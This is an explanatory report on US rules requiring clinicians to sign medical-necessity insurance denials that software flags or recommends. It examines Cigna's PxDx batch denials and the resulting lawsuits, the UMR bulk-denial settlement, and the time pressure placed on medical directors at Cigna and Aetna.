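# Laws requiring a clinician to review insurance denials made with algorithms

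## How an insurer denies care, and who has to sign

Many American health insurers check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, meaning clinically appropriate for the particular patient and therefore covered, and they increasingly use software to do the checking. Federal regulators and a growing number of states have responded by requiring a licensed clinician to make or review any denial on medical grounds. These rules include a 2023 regulation for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, and California's 2024 statute SB 1120. Reports that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials in batches drew wide attention to the problem.

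The industry calls this check utilization review. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health research organization KFF, describes three points at which an insurer can carry it out. Prior authorization comes before the care, concurrent review happens during it (for example, during a hospital stay), and retrospective review follows once the care is over and the bill has arrived. A refusal before treatment may mean the patient goes without it, a refusal during a hospital stay may end the stay early, and a refusal afterwards is a dispute about money. Statutes often use the term "adverse determination" for a denial, meaning a decision to refuse, reduce or end coverage on medical grounds.

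### One request, from order to letter

When a doctor orders an MRI scan of a patient's lower back and the plan requires prior authorization, the doctor's staff send the insurer a diagnosis code, a procedure code and usually some clinical notes. Software checks the request first and, if it meets the insurer's criteria, may approve it without anyone at the insurer reading it. Otherwise the request goes to a nurse, who compares the notes with written guidelines (for example, whether the patient has tried six weeks of physical therapy) and may ask for missing records. The nurse can usually approve the scan but often cannot deny it. A request that still fails the criteria goes to a medical director, a physician whom the insurer employs or contracts with, who either approves it or signs the denial. Details vary by insurer, but this is the usual order.

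Many laws reserve medical denials for a physician or other qualified clinician but let insurers approve requests however they choose, because a wrong approval costs the insurer some money, while a wrong denial can deprive the patient of treatment. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that insurers approve most prior authorization requests, so software can clear the obvious ones and leave reviewers more time for the rest. But the medical director then sees only files that one or two earlier steps have failed to approve, which makes the queue a list of probable denials. A director who signed them all without reading them might still be right fairly often, so careless signing is hard to detect from the results alone.

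The rules requiring clinician review mostly apply to denials made on medical grounds. An insurer can also deny a claim because the plan excludes the service, and KFF notes that state utilization review laws do not necessarily cover these administrative denials. So the insurer's classification of a denial can determine whether a clinician must review it.

The insurer then sends the patient a denial letter. For employer plans, *Claims procedure* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the letter to include the specific reasons for the denial, the plan provisions behind them, and how to appeal. If the insurer relied on an internal guideline, the letter must disclose that and either reproduce the guideline or offer a free copy. For a medical necessity denial, the letter must explain the clinical judgment as it applies to the patient or promise an explanation on request. The insurer can therefore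 lawfully withhold the clinical reasoning until the patient asks for it. The letter also doesn't have to state how long anyone spent on the file.

The patient then has at least 180 days to file an internal appeal, which the plan decides. The federal standard is stricter at this stage. The person deciding the appeal cannot be the one who made the first decision, or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the first decision. If the denial rested on medical judgment, the decider must consult a health professional who is trained in the relevant field and had no part in the original denial. If the internal appeal fails, a patient with private coverage can seek external review by a body independent of the plan, an option that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended across the private market.

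Mello and colleagues report that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, so for most patients who are denied care, the first decision is final and the safeguards on appeal never apply. They also cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans that found an overturn rate of nearly 82% on appeal. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so this rate doesn't prove that four in five of all denials are wrong.

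### Four kinds of software

"Coverage algorithm" is a loose term for any software that recommends, sorts or makes coverage decisions. These programs have little in common technically.

The simplest algorithm is a list that matches diagnosis codes with the procedures the insurer will pay for. A claim is flagged if its pair isn't on the list. A decision tree is a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, such as how long the pain has lasted, whether the patient has tried physical therapy, and whether there is any sign of nerve damage. Because a person wrote every branch, someone can in principle trace why a request failed. Insurers have used both kinds for years.

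A predictive model, by contrast, is trained on past cases to estimate an outcome for a new one, such as the chance that a reviewer would approve the request or the number of days a patient will need in a nursing home. Nobody writes the rule down, which makes the result harder to dispute. Mello and colleagues also worry that a model trained on an insurer's old denials treats them all as correct, including the wrong ones. An insurer can use a language model, the newest kind, to pull facts out of a long medical record, summarize the notes for a reviewer or draft the letter.

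The best count of how many insurers use such tools comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators work together. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues analysed answers that sixteen states required from 93 companies over the winter of 2024–25. Seventy-eight of the companies, or 84%, were using AI or machine learning.

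The 84% covers every part of the business, including marketing and fraud detection. The regulators also deliberately counted generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique that long predates the current interest in AI, as Humphreys (2025) explains in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. But the survey's definition leaves out scorecards that map fixed characteristics to decisions, and it separates machine learning from ordinary algorithms that follow preset rules. An insurer that denied claims by matching them against a list could therefore truthfully have answered that it used no AI.

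Of 76 companies selling individual policies, 52 (68%) said they were using AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, or planning or exploring it, and 29 of those had it in production. Only nine (12%) gave such an answer for denials, with four in production and five still at the research stage. The report's executive summary overstates this by describing the 12% as companies that "use" AI to deny requests. Employer policies show the same tilt towards approval. Humphreys counts 47 companies for approvals and 7 for denials among small-group policies, and 45 and 5 among large-group policies. Another table in the staff report lists only 18 companies with any prior authorization AI in production, which is hard to reconcile with 29 in the individual market alone. The answers are also about two years old, and use has presumably grown.

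The low count for denials is less reassuring if software influences the reviewer before the human decision. Several insurers told the regulators that people make every denial, and some also described tools that find relevant passages in a record or summarize it for the clinician. Such a company can honestly answer "no" to the question about AI denials, even though software has chosen what the reviewer reads first. Mello and colleagues list this as one way to get a "toothless human-in-the-loop", because the summary may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer.

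### Which law covers which patient

Who has to sign a denial depends on who bears the cost of the coverage, and many patients could not say who that is.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, sets the rules for Medicare Advantage plans. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), those rules require a physician or other health professional with expertise in the field to review denials based on medical necessity.

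State law governs insured plans, the policies that people buy for themselves or that an employer buys from an insurer. SB 1120 and similar laws in other states apply to these plans. As a federal minimum, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) extends the employer-plan rules on internal appeals to insurers generally and entitles patients to see the claim file and present evidence.

Many employers, though, buy no insurance policy for their workers. They pay the medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurer only to run the plan. According to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), 71% of workers with employer coverage are in such self-funded plans, 25% at firms with fewer than 200 workers and 85% at larger ones. Most of these plans fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, and mostly escape state insurance law. (The survey also includes state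 and local government employers, whose plans ERISA exempts, so the share under ERISA is somewhat lower.)

An employer plan that buys no insurance policy escapes state insurance law because of three clauses in ERISA. The first overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. The second, the "saving" clause, spares state laws that regulate insurance. The third, the "deemer" clause, stops a state from treating the benefit plan itself as an insurance business, as the Congressional Research Service (2001) explains. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, filed in a case of the Supreme Court's 1989 term, argued that states may therefore regulate an employer plan indirectly, through the insurer that sells it a policy, but may not regulate a plan that has no policy. The Court agreed in 1990. States keep power over insurers, however.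 In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Court let stand a state law giving members of health maintenance organizations an independent review of denials.

Two neighbours in California can have cards from the same insurer, whose software screens both their requests, but SB 1120 may protect only the one whose employer bought a policy.

ERISA, which governs self-funded employer plans, promises anyone whose claim is denied a "full and fair review", a phrase that the Federal Register (2000) quotes from section 503 of the act. The claims regulation applies this standard to appeals. Its paragraphs on the first denial set deadlines and the contents of the letter but do not require a clinician. According to KFF, no guidance or updated regulation has settled what "full and fair" means when software is involved. The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA's claims rules, accused a large claims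 administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without judging medical necessity case by case. The case ended in a settlement with a fund for the patients. Many self-funded plans probably do send medical denials to a doctor, since the insurers that run them also sell state-regulated plans, and many insurers voluntarily pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization.

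Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, had a rule about who can deny care before the current concern with AI. The rule applies to managed care, in which a state pays private plans to arrange care. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coverage and authorization of services*, any decision to deny a request, or to authorize less than the doctor asked for, must come from "an individual who has appropriate expertise" in the patient's medical, behavioral health or long-term care needs. The earlier version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), required "a health care professional" with appropriate clinical expertise. The change presumably allows for people who assess long-term care without being clinicians, but it also means that the rule no longer requires a licence.

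MACPAC, Congress's advisory commission on Medicaid, wants an explicit answer on whether "an individual" must personally examine a denial that software has proposed. Its *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) recommends guidance from CMS that a person with appropriate expertise must review and authorize every medical necessity denial, including these. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the commissioners also voted to seek a reviewer rule for fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays for care directly. Nearly all states and plans had told MACPAC that they do not use automation for final clinical decisions, but the commission found that state and federal officials have limited visibility into what the plans do, so this assurance depends largely on the plans' own accounts.

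### Days and minutes

All these regimes set a turnaround limit, which is the legal deadline for telling the patient or doctor the decision. Under the ERISA claims regulation, a plan has 72 hours for an urgent request, 15 days for other requests made before care, and 30 days for claims made after care, with extensions in some cases. Medicaid managed care plans have 72 hours for expedited requests and seven days for standard ones, down from 14 before 2026.

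Review time is the minutes or seconds a reviewer spends on one case, as distinct from the time a plan has to make a decision. A request can sit in a queue for six days, get forty seconds of a doctor's attention, and still be decided within the plan's seven-day limit. No rule sets a minimum review time. A shorter deadline may even reduce it, since the same number of reviewers must finish each case sooner. Medicaid plans must now publish the average and median time between a request and its decision, but these figures are little help in judging review time. A low median could equally result from good software, plenty of staff, or doctors who sign without reading.

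Rubber-stamping and automation bias can both go unnoticed in that gap. Rubber-stamping means signing a recommended decision without examining the case closely enough to find an error in the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Rubber-stamping can result from workload or pay, and Medicaid's rule bans paying reviewers in ways that reward denials. Automation bias can affect even a conscientious doctor who has enough time to review the case.

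Even if no rule sets how long a review must take, a clinician's signature identifies someone who is answerable for the decision and ensures that a qualified person had the chance to object. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether that person used the chance. Insurers can tell more easily because their systems can record when a reviewer opens a file and enters a decision. One company told DeFrain and colleagues that its safeguards include "decision timing monitoring tools designed to detect potential automation bias" among staff who rely on AI. The published survey does not name the company or report what the tools found.

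## Cigna's PxDx system: doctors who signed denials in batches

The best-known case of doctors quickly signing denials comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker and colleagues published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. They reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They relied on internal company documents and accounts from former Cigna doctors and executives, some of whom spoke anonymously. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and much of the rest of the report.

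### How a mismatch became a signed denial

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It is a simple coverage algorithm built on a fixed list that pairs each test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. After the patient has received care and the doctor's office has sent the bill, software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on the claim against the list. Cigna automatically pays claims that match. The software flags the rest and sends them to a medical director to deny on medical grounds.

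Former employees told the reporters that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. That is a fifth of a second per claim, faster than the average in the documents.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. At four minutes each, the time Cigna allotted for a prior authorization, they would have taken 20,000 hours. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 denials by one medical director in the first two months of 2022, more than 80,000 by another and more than 63,000 by a third. If the 300,000 covers the same two months, as it seems to, these three people signed the great majority.

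The 1.2 seconds is an average, and the article doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time. The doctors may have stopped now and then to read an odd-looking claim properly, but they could not have done this often. At that average, 200 claims take four minutes in total, so at most one claim in 200 could have had a four-minute review, and only if the doctors spent no time on the other 199.

### The vitamin D claim

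Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and in the fall of 2021 a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's plan, refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Van Terheyden filed an internal appeal. In April 2022 a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no "previously documented Vitamin D deficiency". Under that standard, Cigna would rarely cover the test that first diagnoses a deficiency. He then requested an external review. In late June, seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary and appropriate, and Cigna eventually paid.

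Speed may explain the first denial, but more time might not have prevented the second. The doctor who handled the internal appeal cited van Terheyden's records, so presumably somebody had looked at them, but the doctor still rejected the claim for a reason that seems circular. The reviewer who reversed the decision, unlike the other two, did not work for Cigna.

One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), filed by patients suing Cigna, puts the share of policyholders who appeal denied claims at roughly 0.2%, though that figure seems to cover denials in general. At 5%, patients would have appealed 15,000 of 300,000 denials, and the other 285,000 would have stood with no review beyond the first doctor's signature. At 0.2%, they would have appealed 600.

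### Why nobody read the files

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who became Cigna's chief medical officer, helped develop PxDx more than a decade ago. He told the reporters that his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer. (UnitedHealthcare did not directly address whether it uses one.)

Muney defended the system on grounds of cost. Former executives said that processing an ordinary medical denial can cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about the same, so for years it was cheaper for Cigna to pay these bills than to question them. Muney said that making doctors review every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more medical directors, which adds to the cost of medicine. He argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, and that some of the care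 on the list could harm patients.

He has a point that the effort spent on a review should be proportionate to the claim. Patients pay for reviewers through their premiums, and few would want a doctor to spend an hour deciding whether to cover a $350 blood test. But Cigna could also have kept paying such claims, as it had been doing.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding autonomic nervous system testing to its PxDx list. The test takes about an hour, needs no needles, and can help detect nerve damage from diabetes or autoimmune disease. Cigna was then paying every claim for it without review. According to an internal presentation, listing the test would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. Cigna added the test despite warnings in the same presentation of "a negative customer experience" and higher out-of-pocket costs for patients.

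The saving comes to about $135 per denial. If a conventional review costs a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing each of those claims individually, and it saved money only because a denial cost almost nothing to issue. If a rule had required a real review of every such claim, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying for the test rather than carry out 17,800 careful reviews a year.

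Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, described the incentive this way: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

### Cigna's answers

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It has since defended itself in public statements and in court.

The company's main answer is that PxDx exists to pay doctors faster. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described it as a simple process that had sped up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. In a longer fact sheet, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the company says that the PxDx list includes about 50 services, that it pays 94% of PxDx claims automatically, and that less than 1% of all its claims end in a PxDx denial.

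These percentages are consistent with the reporters' count. If 6% of PxDx claims fail, 300,000 denials imply that about five million claims went through the list in two months, which is possible for a company covering or administering plans for 18 million people. Cigna can't have added the nerve test to the list to speed up payment, because it was already paying every claim for the test without review.

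Cigna also stresses that PxDx applies only after treatment, so it never stops a patient from getting care. According to the fact sheet, most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a service that PxDx rejects. A doctor can also appeal, or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code and have it paid automatically. This is a fair answer to the concern that PxDx blocks operations, but van Terheyden still got a $350 bill. The ease of fixing a denial with a new code also suggests that many of PxDx's "medical" denials are really about paperwork.

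The fact sheet compares PxDx with Medicare, whose administrators also reject claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code and, unlike Cigna, don't let the treating doctor discuss the decision with a medical director. ProPublica, however, reports that the automatic system in Medicare and Medicaid blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds, the kind of denial the clinician rules cover.

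Cigna says that the savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Muney was certain that PxDx had improved the company's bottom line and had saved "billions of dollars". Both accounts may be partly right, because an employer that funds its own plan keeps the saving from a denied claim, while Cigna keeps it if the claim falls under an insurance policy Cigna sold.

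Cigna says PxDx is software that matches codes and involves no algorithm, artificial intelligence or machine learning. It is right that nothing in PxDx learns or predicts, but a fixed procedure for sorting claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The software's use matters more than its label. In its formal answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

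In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which each side summarized its case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. They said that medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That list does not include the patient's medical records. The two sides are therefore closer on the facts than their language suggests, and much of their dispute is over whether a doctor who checks a pair of codes against a policy has made a medical decision.

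Some people inside Cigna had doubts early on. A former official who helped conceive the programme told the reporters that "it might fall into a legal gray zone", but said the legal department had approved it. The Maryland Insurance Administration, which regulates insurers in van Terheyden's state, thought that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirement that reviews be objective and flexible.

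### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, in a proposed class action on behalf of others whose claims PxDx had denied. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. Its brief, filed by Cigna (2024), even enlisted the investigation in its own defence, citing Muney's explanation that PxDx cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. (In the same article, Muney says PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".)

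In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California granted part of the defendants' motion to dismiss and denied the rest (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A judge deciding such a motion generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The ruling therefore did not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

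The six plaintiffs brought three claims. Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits under ERISA because none of them had identified a plan term that covered the particular service. Suzanne Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's medical coverage policy on ultrasound scans, but that policy is a guideline for deciding insurance claims, not the plan itself.

She and two others also lost their remaining claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that PxDx had not handled their cases, because a PxDx denial always comes with a separate letter and they had received none. The three had no evidence to the contrary. Patients who want to challenge a review process must first show that the insurer used it on them, and the insurer holds most of the records that could prove it.

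The other three plaintiffs kept their claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, which includes the duty to follow the plan's terms. They alleged that Cigna's policies promised a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Courts often give plan administrators wide latitude to interpret their own plans, and Drozd assumed that Cigna had that latitude. He still found that Cigna could not read the promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

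Two of the three plaintiffs also kept a claim under California's unfair competition law; the third, Randall Rentsch, had sued too late. The claim rests on a section of the state's Health and Safety Code that lets only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 later added rules on software to that section. Drozd reasoned that, on the facts alleged, the algorithm was issuing the denials, and doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee it.

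The statute sets no minimum review time, but the judge treated the short review time as evidence that no doctor had made the decision. A clinician review requirement is therefore more demanding than its wording suggests, at least when reviews are this short. The ruling gives much less guidance on a doctor who spends forty seconds or two minutes on a claim.

Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California claim. Drozd disagreed, relying on the ERISA clause that preserves state insurance laws. He held that the licensed-reviewer rule regulates insurance because it changes what insurers and customers may agree to. For example, Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets someone without a licence decide what is medically necessary.

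That reasoning probably can't help members of self-funded plans. The fiduciary claim could help them in any state if the plan documents promise a medical director's decision, because the claim depends on federal law and the plan's own wording. But whoever drafts the plan could presumably remove that promise.

The case has moved slowly since then. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, lists only two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch, so the California claim now rests on Dababneh alone. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The last brief on that request would be due in March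 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

A similar suit, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in Connecticut in November 2023. Law360's case page, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), records that Cigna sought to have it dismissed as the product of a "misleading" news article. The two sets of plaintiffs are sharing discovery, and Cigna's witnesses will testify only once for both cases. Their testimony may establish what a medical director saw on the screen, and for how long, before signing a batch of denials.

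### UMR: bulk denials in self-funded plans

The Labor Department sued UMR over bulk denials on 31 July 2023, one week after the California patients sued Cigna. UMR, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles claims for at least 2,136 self-funded employer plans. The US Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) concerned claims for emergency room visits and urine drug screens.

For about 371 of the plans, UMR used lists of diagnosis codes to decide emergency claims. If none of the codes on a claim was on the relevant list, UMR denied it without further review, according to the department. This method closely resembles PxDx but was less suited to the legal test, because emergency coverage depends on whether a "prudent layperson", someone with average medical knowledge, could reasonably have thought the symptoms needed immediate attention. A patient whose crushing chest pain turns out to be heartburn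 may still have been right to go to the hospital, so a final diagnosis can't settle the question. UMR also told patients in its notices that their plan excluded the treatment, although the department found no such exclusion in the plan documents.

The department alleged that UMR used no list for drug screens and denied every claim from August 2015 to August 2018, while telling patients that the tests were not medically necessary. UMR then began paying for screens done in emergency rooms and urgent care centres, because it had found that 98% of its emergency-room denials were overturned on appeal. It kept denying screens done elsewhere. People with stronger cases may be more likely to appeal, but that can hardly explain a 98% reversal rate.

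The two sides settled after several days of mediation and filed their agreement on 7 February 2025. Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025) reports that the judge signed it on 19 March. The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) requires UMR to pay, or cause others to pay, at least $20.25 million. Patients receive $68.85 for each denied drug screen, or up to $172.12 if they can prove they paid more. UMR must reprocess the emergency claims of its current client plans, while members of former client plans can recover up to $353.22 per claim with proof of payment. UMR admitted no wrongdoing. It said it had stopped using both policies, and it is not allowed to revive them unless the law changes.

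Most of the money comes from the employers. Under the order, UMR charges the payments to its client plans, which would have paid the claims if UMR had approved them. UMR itself pays the administrative costs and a penalty of 10% of the drug-screen payments, and must ensure the total reaches the minimum.

The Labor Department won this settlement without any rule requiring a doctor's signature. It relied on ERISA's duties to act prudently, follow the plan documents and explain denials properly. The order bans two policies but doesn't require UMR to have a clinician review the claims it once denied in bulk. A company that replaced those policies with a fast electronic signature would raise the same question that the California court has yet to try.

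## Cigna's handle times: four minutes for a prior authorization

PxDx handled bills for care that patients had already received. Prior authorization requests, which are for care not yet given, went to Cigna's medical directors one at a time, so a doctor had to open each case before deciding it. Cigna allotted four minutes to each request. That is 200 times the 1.2 seconds that reporters found for PxDx, but it is still a short time to read a medical record and check whether someone else has misread it.

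The four-minute figure comes from a second investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). It tells the story of Debby Day, a physician who was a Cigna medical director from November 2005 until late spring 2022. Rucker and Armstrong also interviewed two other former medical directors, whom they found without Day's help, and obtained emails, a recorded phone call and the company's productivity spreadsheets for January and February 2022.

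The recommendations Day reviewed came from nurses, not software. Cigna's nurses sent doctors the cases they wanted to deny or were unsure about, and drafted the wording for denials. A doctor in a hurry could paste that wording into the decision and move on. Day and another former director said this was common enough to have a name, "click and close". Cigna said it had never heard of the term and would not tolerate the behaviour, and that its medical directors may not "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation.

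### How the score worked

Each month Cigna shared a dashboard with more than 70 of its doctors, who could compare their output with everyone else's. The dashboard listed a handle time for every type of task: four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half for a decision about a hospital discharge. Cigna says the handle time was the average its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as the most they should take.

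One figure on the dashboard looked like a productivity score, and Cigna would not explain how it calculated it. The reporters worked out a formula that fits:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted to that type of case, added up over all types) ÷ minutes worked in the month

The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the listed doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna replied that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that the formula might be too, but did not say what was wrong with either. A wrong formula is unlikely to match so many scores by chance.

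A doctor who spent an eight-hour day only on prior authorizations, at four minutes each, would decide 120 cases and score 100%. A colleague who took twelve minutes per case would decide 40. The formula would still credit only four minutes per case, or 160 of the 480 minutes worked, so the colleague would score 33%.

| Minutes spent per case | Cases in eight hours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 133% |
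| 4 | 120 | 100% |
| 5.7 | 84 | 70% |
| 12 | 40 | 33% |

By October 2020 Cigna had put Day on a performance improvement plan and warned her that she could lose her job if she scored below 70%. The known handle times are from 2022, but if a prior authorization was already set at four minutes in 2020, a 70% score allowed an average of about 5.7 minutes. A doctor scoring 70% could spend 20 minutes on one case every hour and still have a little over four minutes for each of the others. At 100%, the same 20-minute case would leave less than three minutes for each of the others. Both examples assume a day without meetings or breaks.

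Cigna described the measure differently, as the share of a doctor's time spent on medical judgment rather than on meetings or training. The formula partly supports this. If every doctor took exactly the handle time, a score of 70% would mean that 30% of the day was spent on something else. But doctors work at different speeds, and the formula gives the same score to a doctor who spends half the day in meetings and half reading files at the standard pace as to one who reads files all day at half that pace. Some doctors also scored above 100%, which is impossible for a share of the working day. They must have worked faster than the handle times, unless they worked hours that they didn't log.

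Day's target was slightly below the median for medical directors, so her managers were not asking for exceptional speed. She was slow by Cigna's standards, but a third of her peers had lower scores in January 2022, and a quarter did in February.

### What Day found by reading the files

Day told the reporters about three mistakes that stayed with her. In the first, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day corrected the name, which almost certainly prevented a denial. In the second, a nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. The third case came to Day on appeal. Cigna had refused a test as unnecessary for someone with a sexually transmitted disease, but the patient had toenail fungus.

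A doctor who reads only the nurse's summary can't catch errors like these, because the errors are in the summary. Refusing a neck ultrasound is sensible if the file shows no sign of a neck problem. To catch the error, the doctor has to check the clinical notes, which is the time-consuming part of the job.

Three remembered cases are weak evidence of how often such errors occurred in the more than 16 years Day worked at Cigna. An email from a fellow medical director gives her complaint some support. It called reports by "the overseas nurses" (Cigna had moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines) "messes". Cigna calls Day a "disgruntled former employee" whose view does not represent the work of its other clinicians. However, Day was willing to restrict care. Early in her time at the company, she noticed doctors giving an expensive antibody treatment to patients who had no medical need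 for it, and she wrote the policy that restricted it. She says this saved Cigna millions of dollars and earned her bonuses and stock options.

Day's main objection was that the dashboard did not measure whether decisions were correct. She said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them. When she raised the matter in February 2019, her boss answered that the handle times already allowed for complicated cases. He added that transaction volume was one factor the company used to set raises, bonuses and stock awards.

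Cigna told the reporters it was "false" that it tied doctors' pay to denials or handle times. That seems to conflict with the boss's email, since the score was calculated from handle times. The company also said that it did not use the dashboard to evaluate performance, and later that managers might use the score as "one data point" when a doctor differed greatly from peers. But Day had to meet a target score to keep her job. She refused to work faster, and eventually retired. Cigna said in 2024 that it was "reassessing" its use of the dashboard, so its doctors may work to different figures now.

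### Other insurers and review contractors

ProPublica's *Inside the Company Helping America’s Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments* (2024) describes a similar pace at EviCore, a company that many large insurers hire to review requests. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy, became a reviewer there in 2018. Her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes, and many of the requests were outside her specialty. She quit after nine months. EviCore responded that its clinical staff are satisfied and tend to stay. Because Cigna owns EviCore, the matching figure is weak evidence of an industry norm.

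The evidence from Aetna is more independent but older. It comes mostly from a lawsuit over Aetna's refusal in 2014 to cover proton beam therapy for Orrana Cunningham, who had a cancer at the base of her skull. Insurance Journal (2018) reported court records in which one Aetna doctor complained of having to review more than 80 cases a day, or at most six minutes each over eight hours. If they were all prior authorizations, 80 a day would score 67% on Cigna's formula, just short of Day's target. ProPublica cites other court testimony that put an Aetna medical director's workload at up to 10,000 cases a year, or about twelve minutes each in a 2,000-hour year, so the pace evidently varied a good deal within the company.

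The Cunningham trial is also a rare case in which a jury closely examined the reviewers' work. According to Becker's ASC's *Jury awards patient's family $25.5M in Aetna coverage denial case*, jurors saw evidence that two of the doctors had "spent only minutes" on the case. Cunningham's side had faxed Aetna 90 colour pages showing how the therapy would work on her tumour. AJMC's *Jurors' Decision Against Aetna Highlights Proton Beam Therapy in Cancer Care* reports that the diagrams were unreadable black boxes when the pages were shown in court. Anyone at Aetna would have needed a better copy to study them.

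Even so, more time might not have helped Cunningham. Her oncologist testified that an Aetna doctor had conceded on the phone that the therapy might be right for her, but said he could do nothing because Aetna's guideline excluded it. The Aetna doctor said he didn't remember the call and would never have said that. If the oncologist was right, the guideline required a denial regardless of what was in her file. The jury awarded $25.6 million in 2018, and the two sides settled confidentially in 2021 after Aetna appealed.

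Another former Aetna medical director, Jay Ken Iinuma, testified that he never looked at patients' records when deciding whether to approve care. *Aetna Medical Director Routinely Denied Care Without Looking at Patient Records* (2018), a summary of CNN's reporting by the law firm Pond Lehocky Giordano, says he relied on nurses' summaries and defended this as what Aetna had trained him to do. Of the accounts from other insurers, his most closely matches "click and close." Doctors who say they read the records may still read them poorly. HealthLeaders describes insurers' reviewers who made critical errors, which were sometimes contradicted by records they said they had read.

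Staffing plans are another sign of pressure. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that in January 2019 CVS, which owns Aetna, expected 16% more requests that year in the division handling its Medicare Advantage members, but planned to cut the team reviewing those requests from 242 people to 220. That would have meant about 28% more requests per person, although CVS was counting on software to approve some of them automatically.

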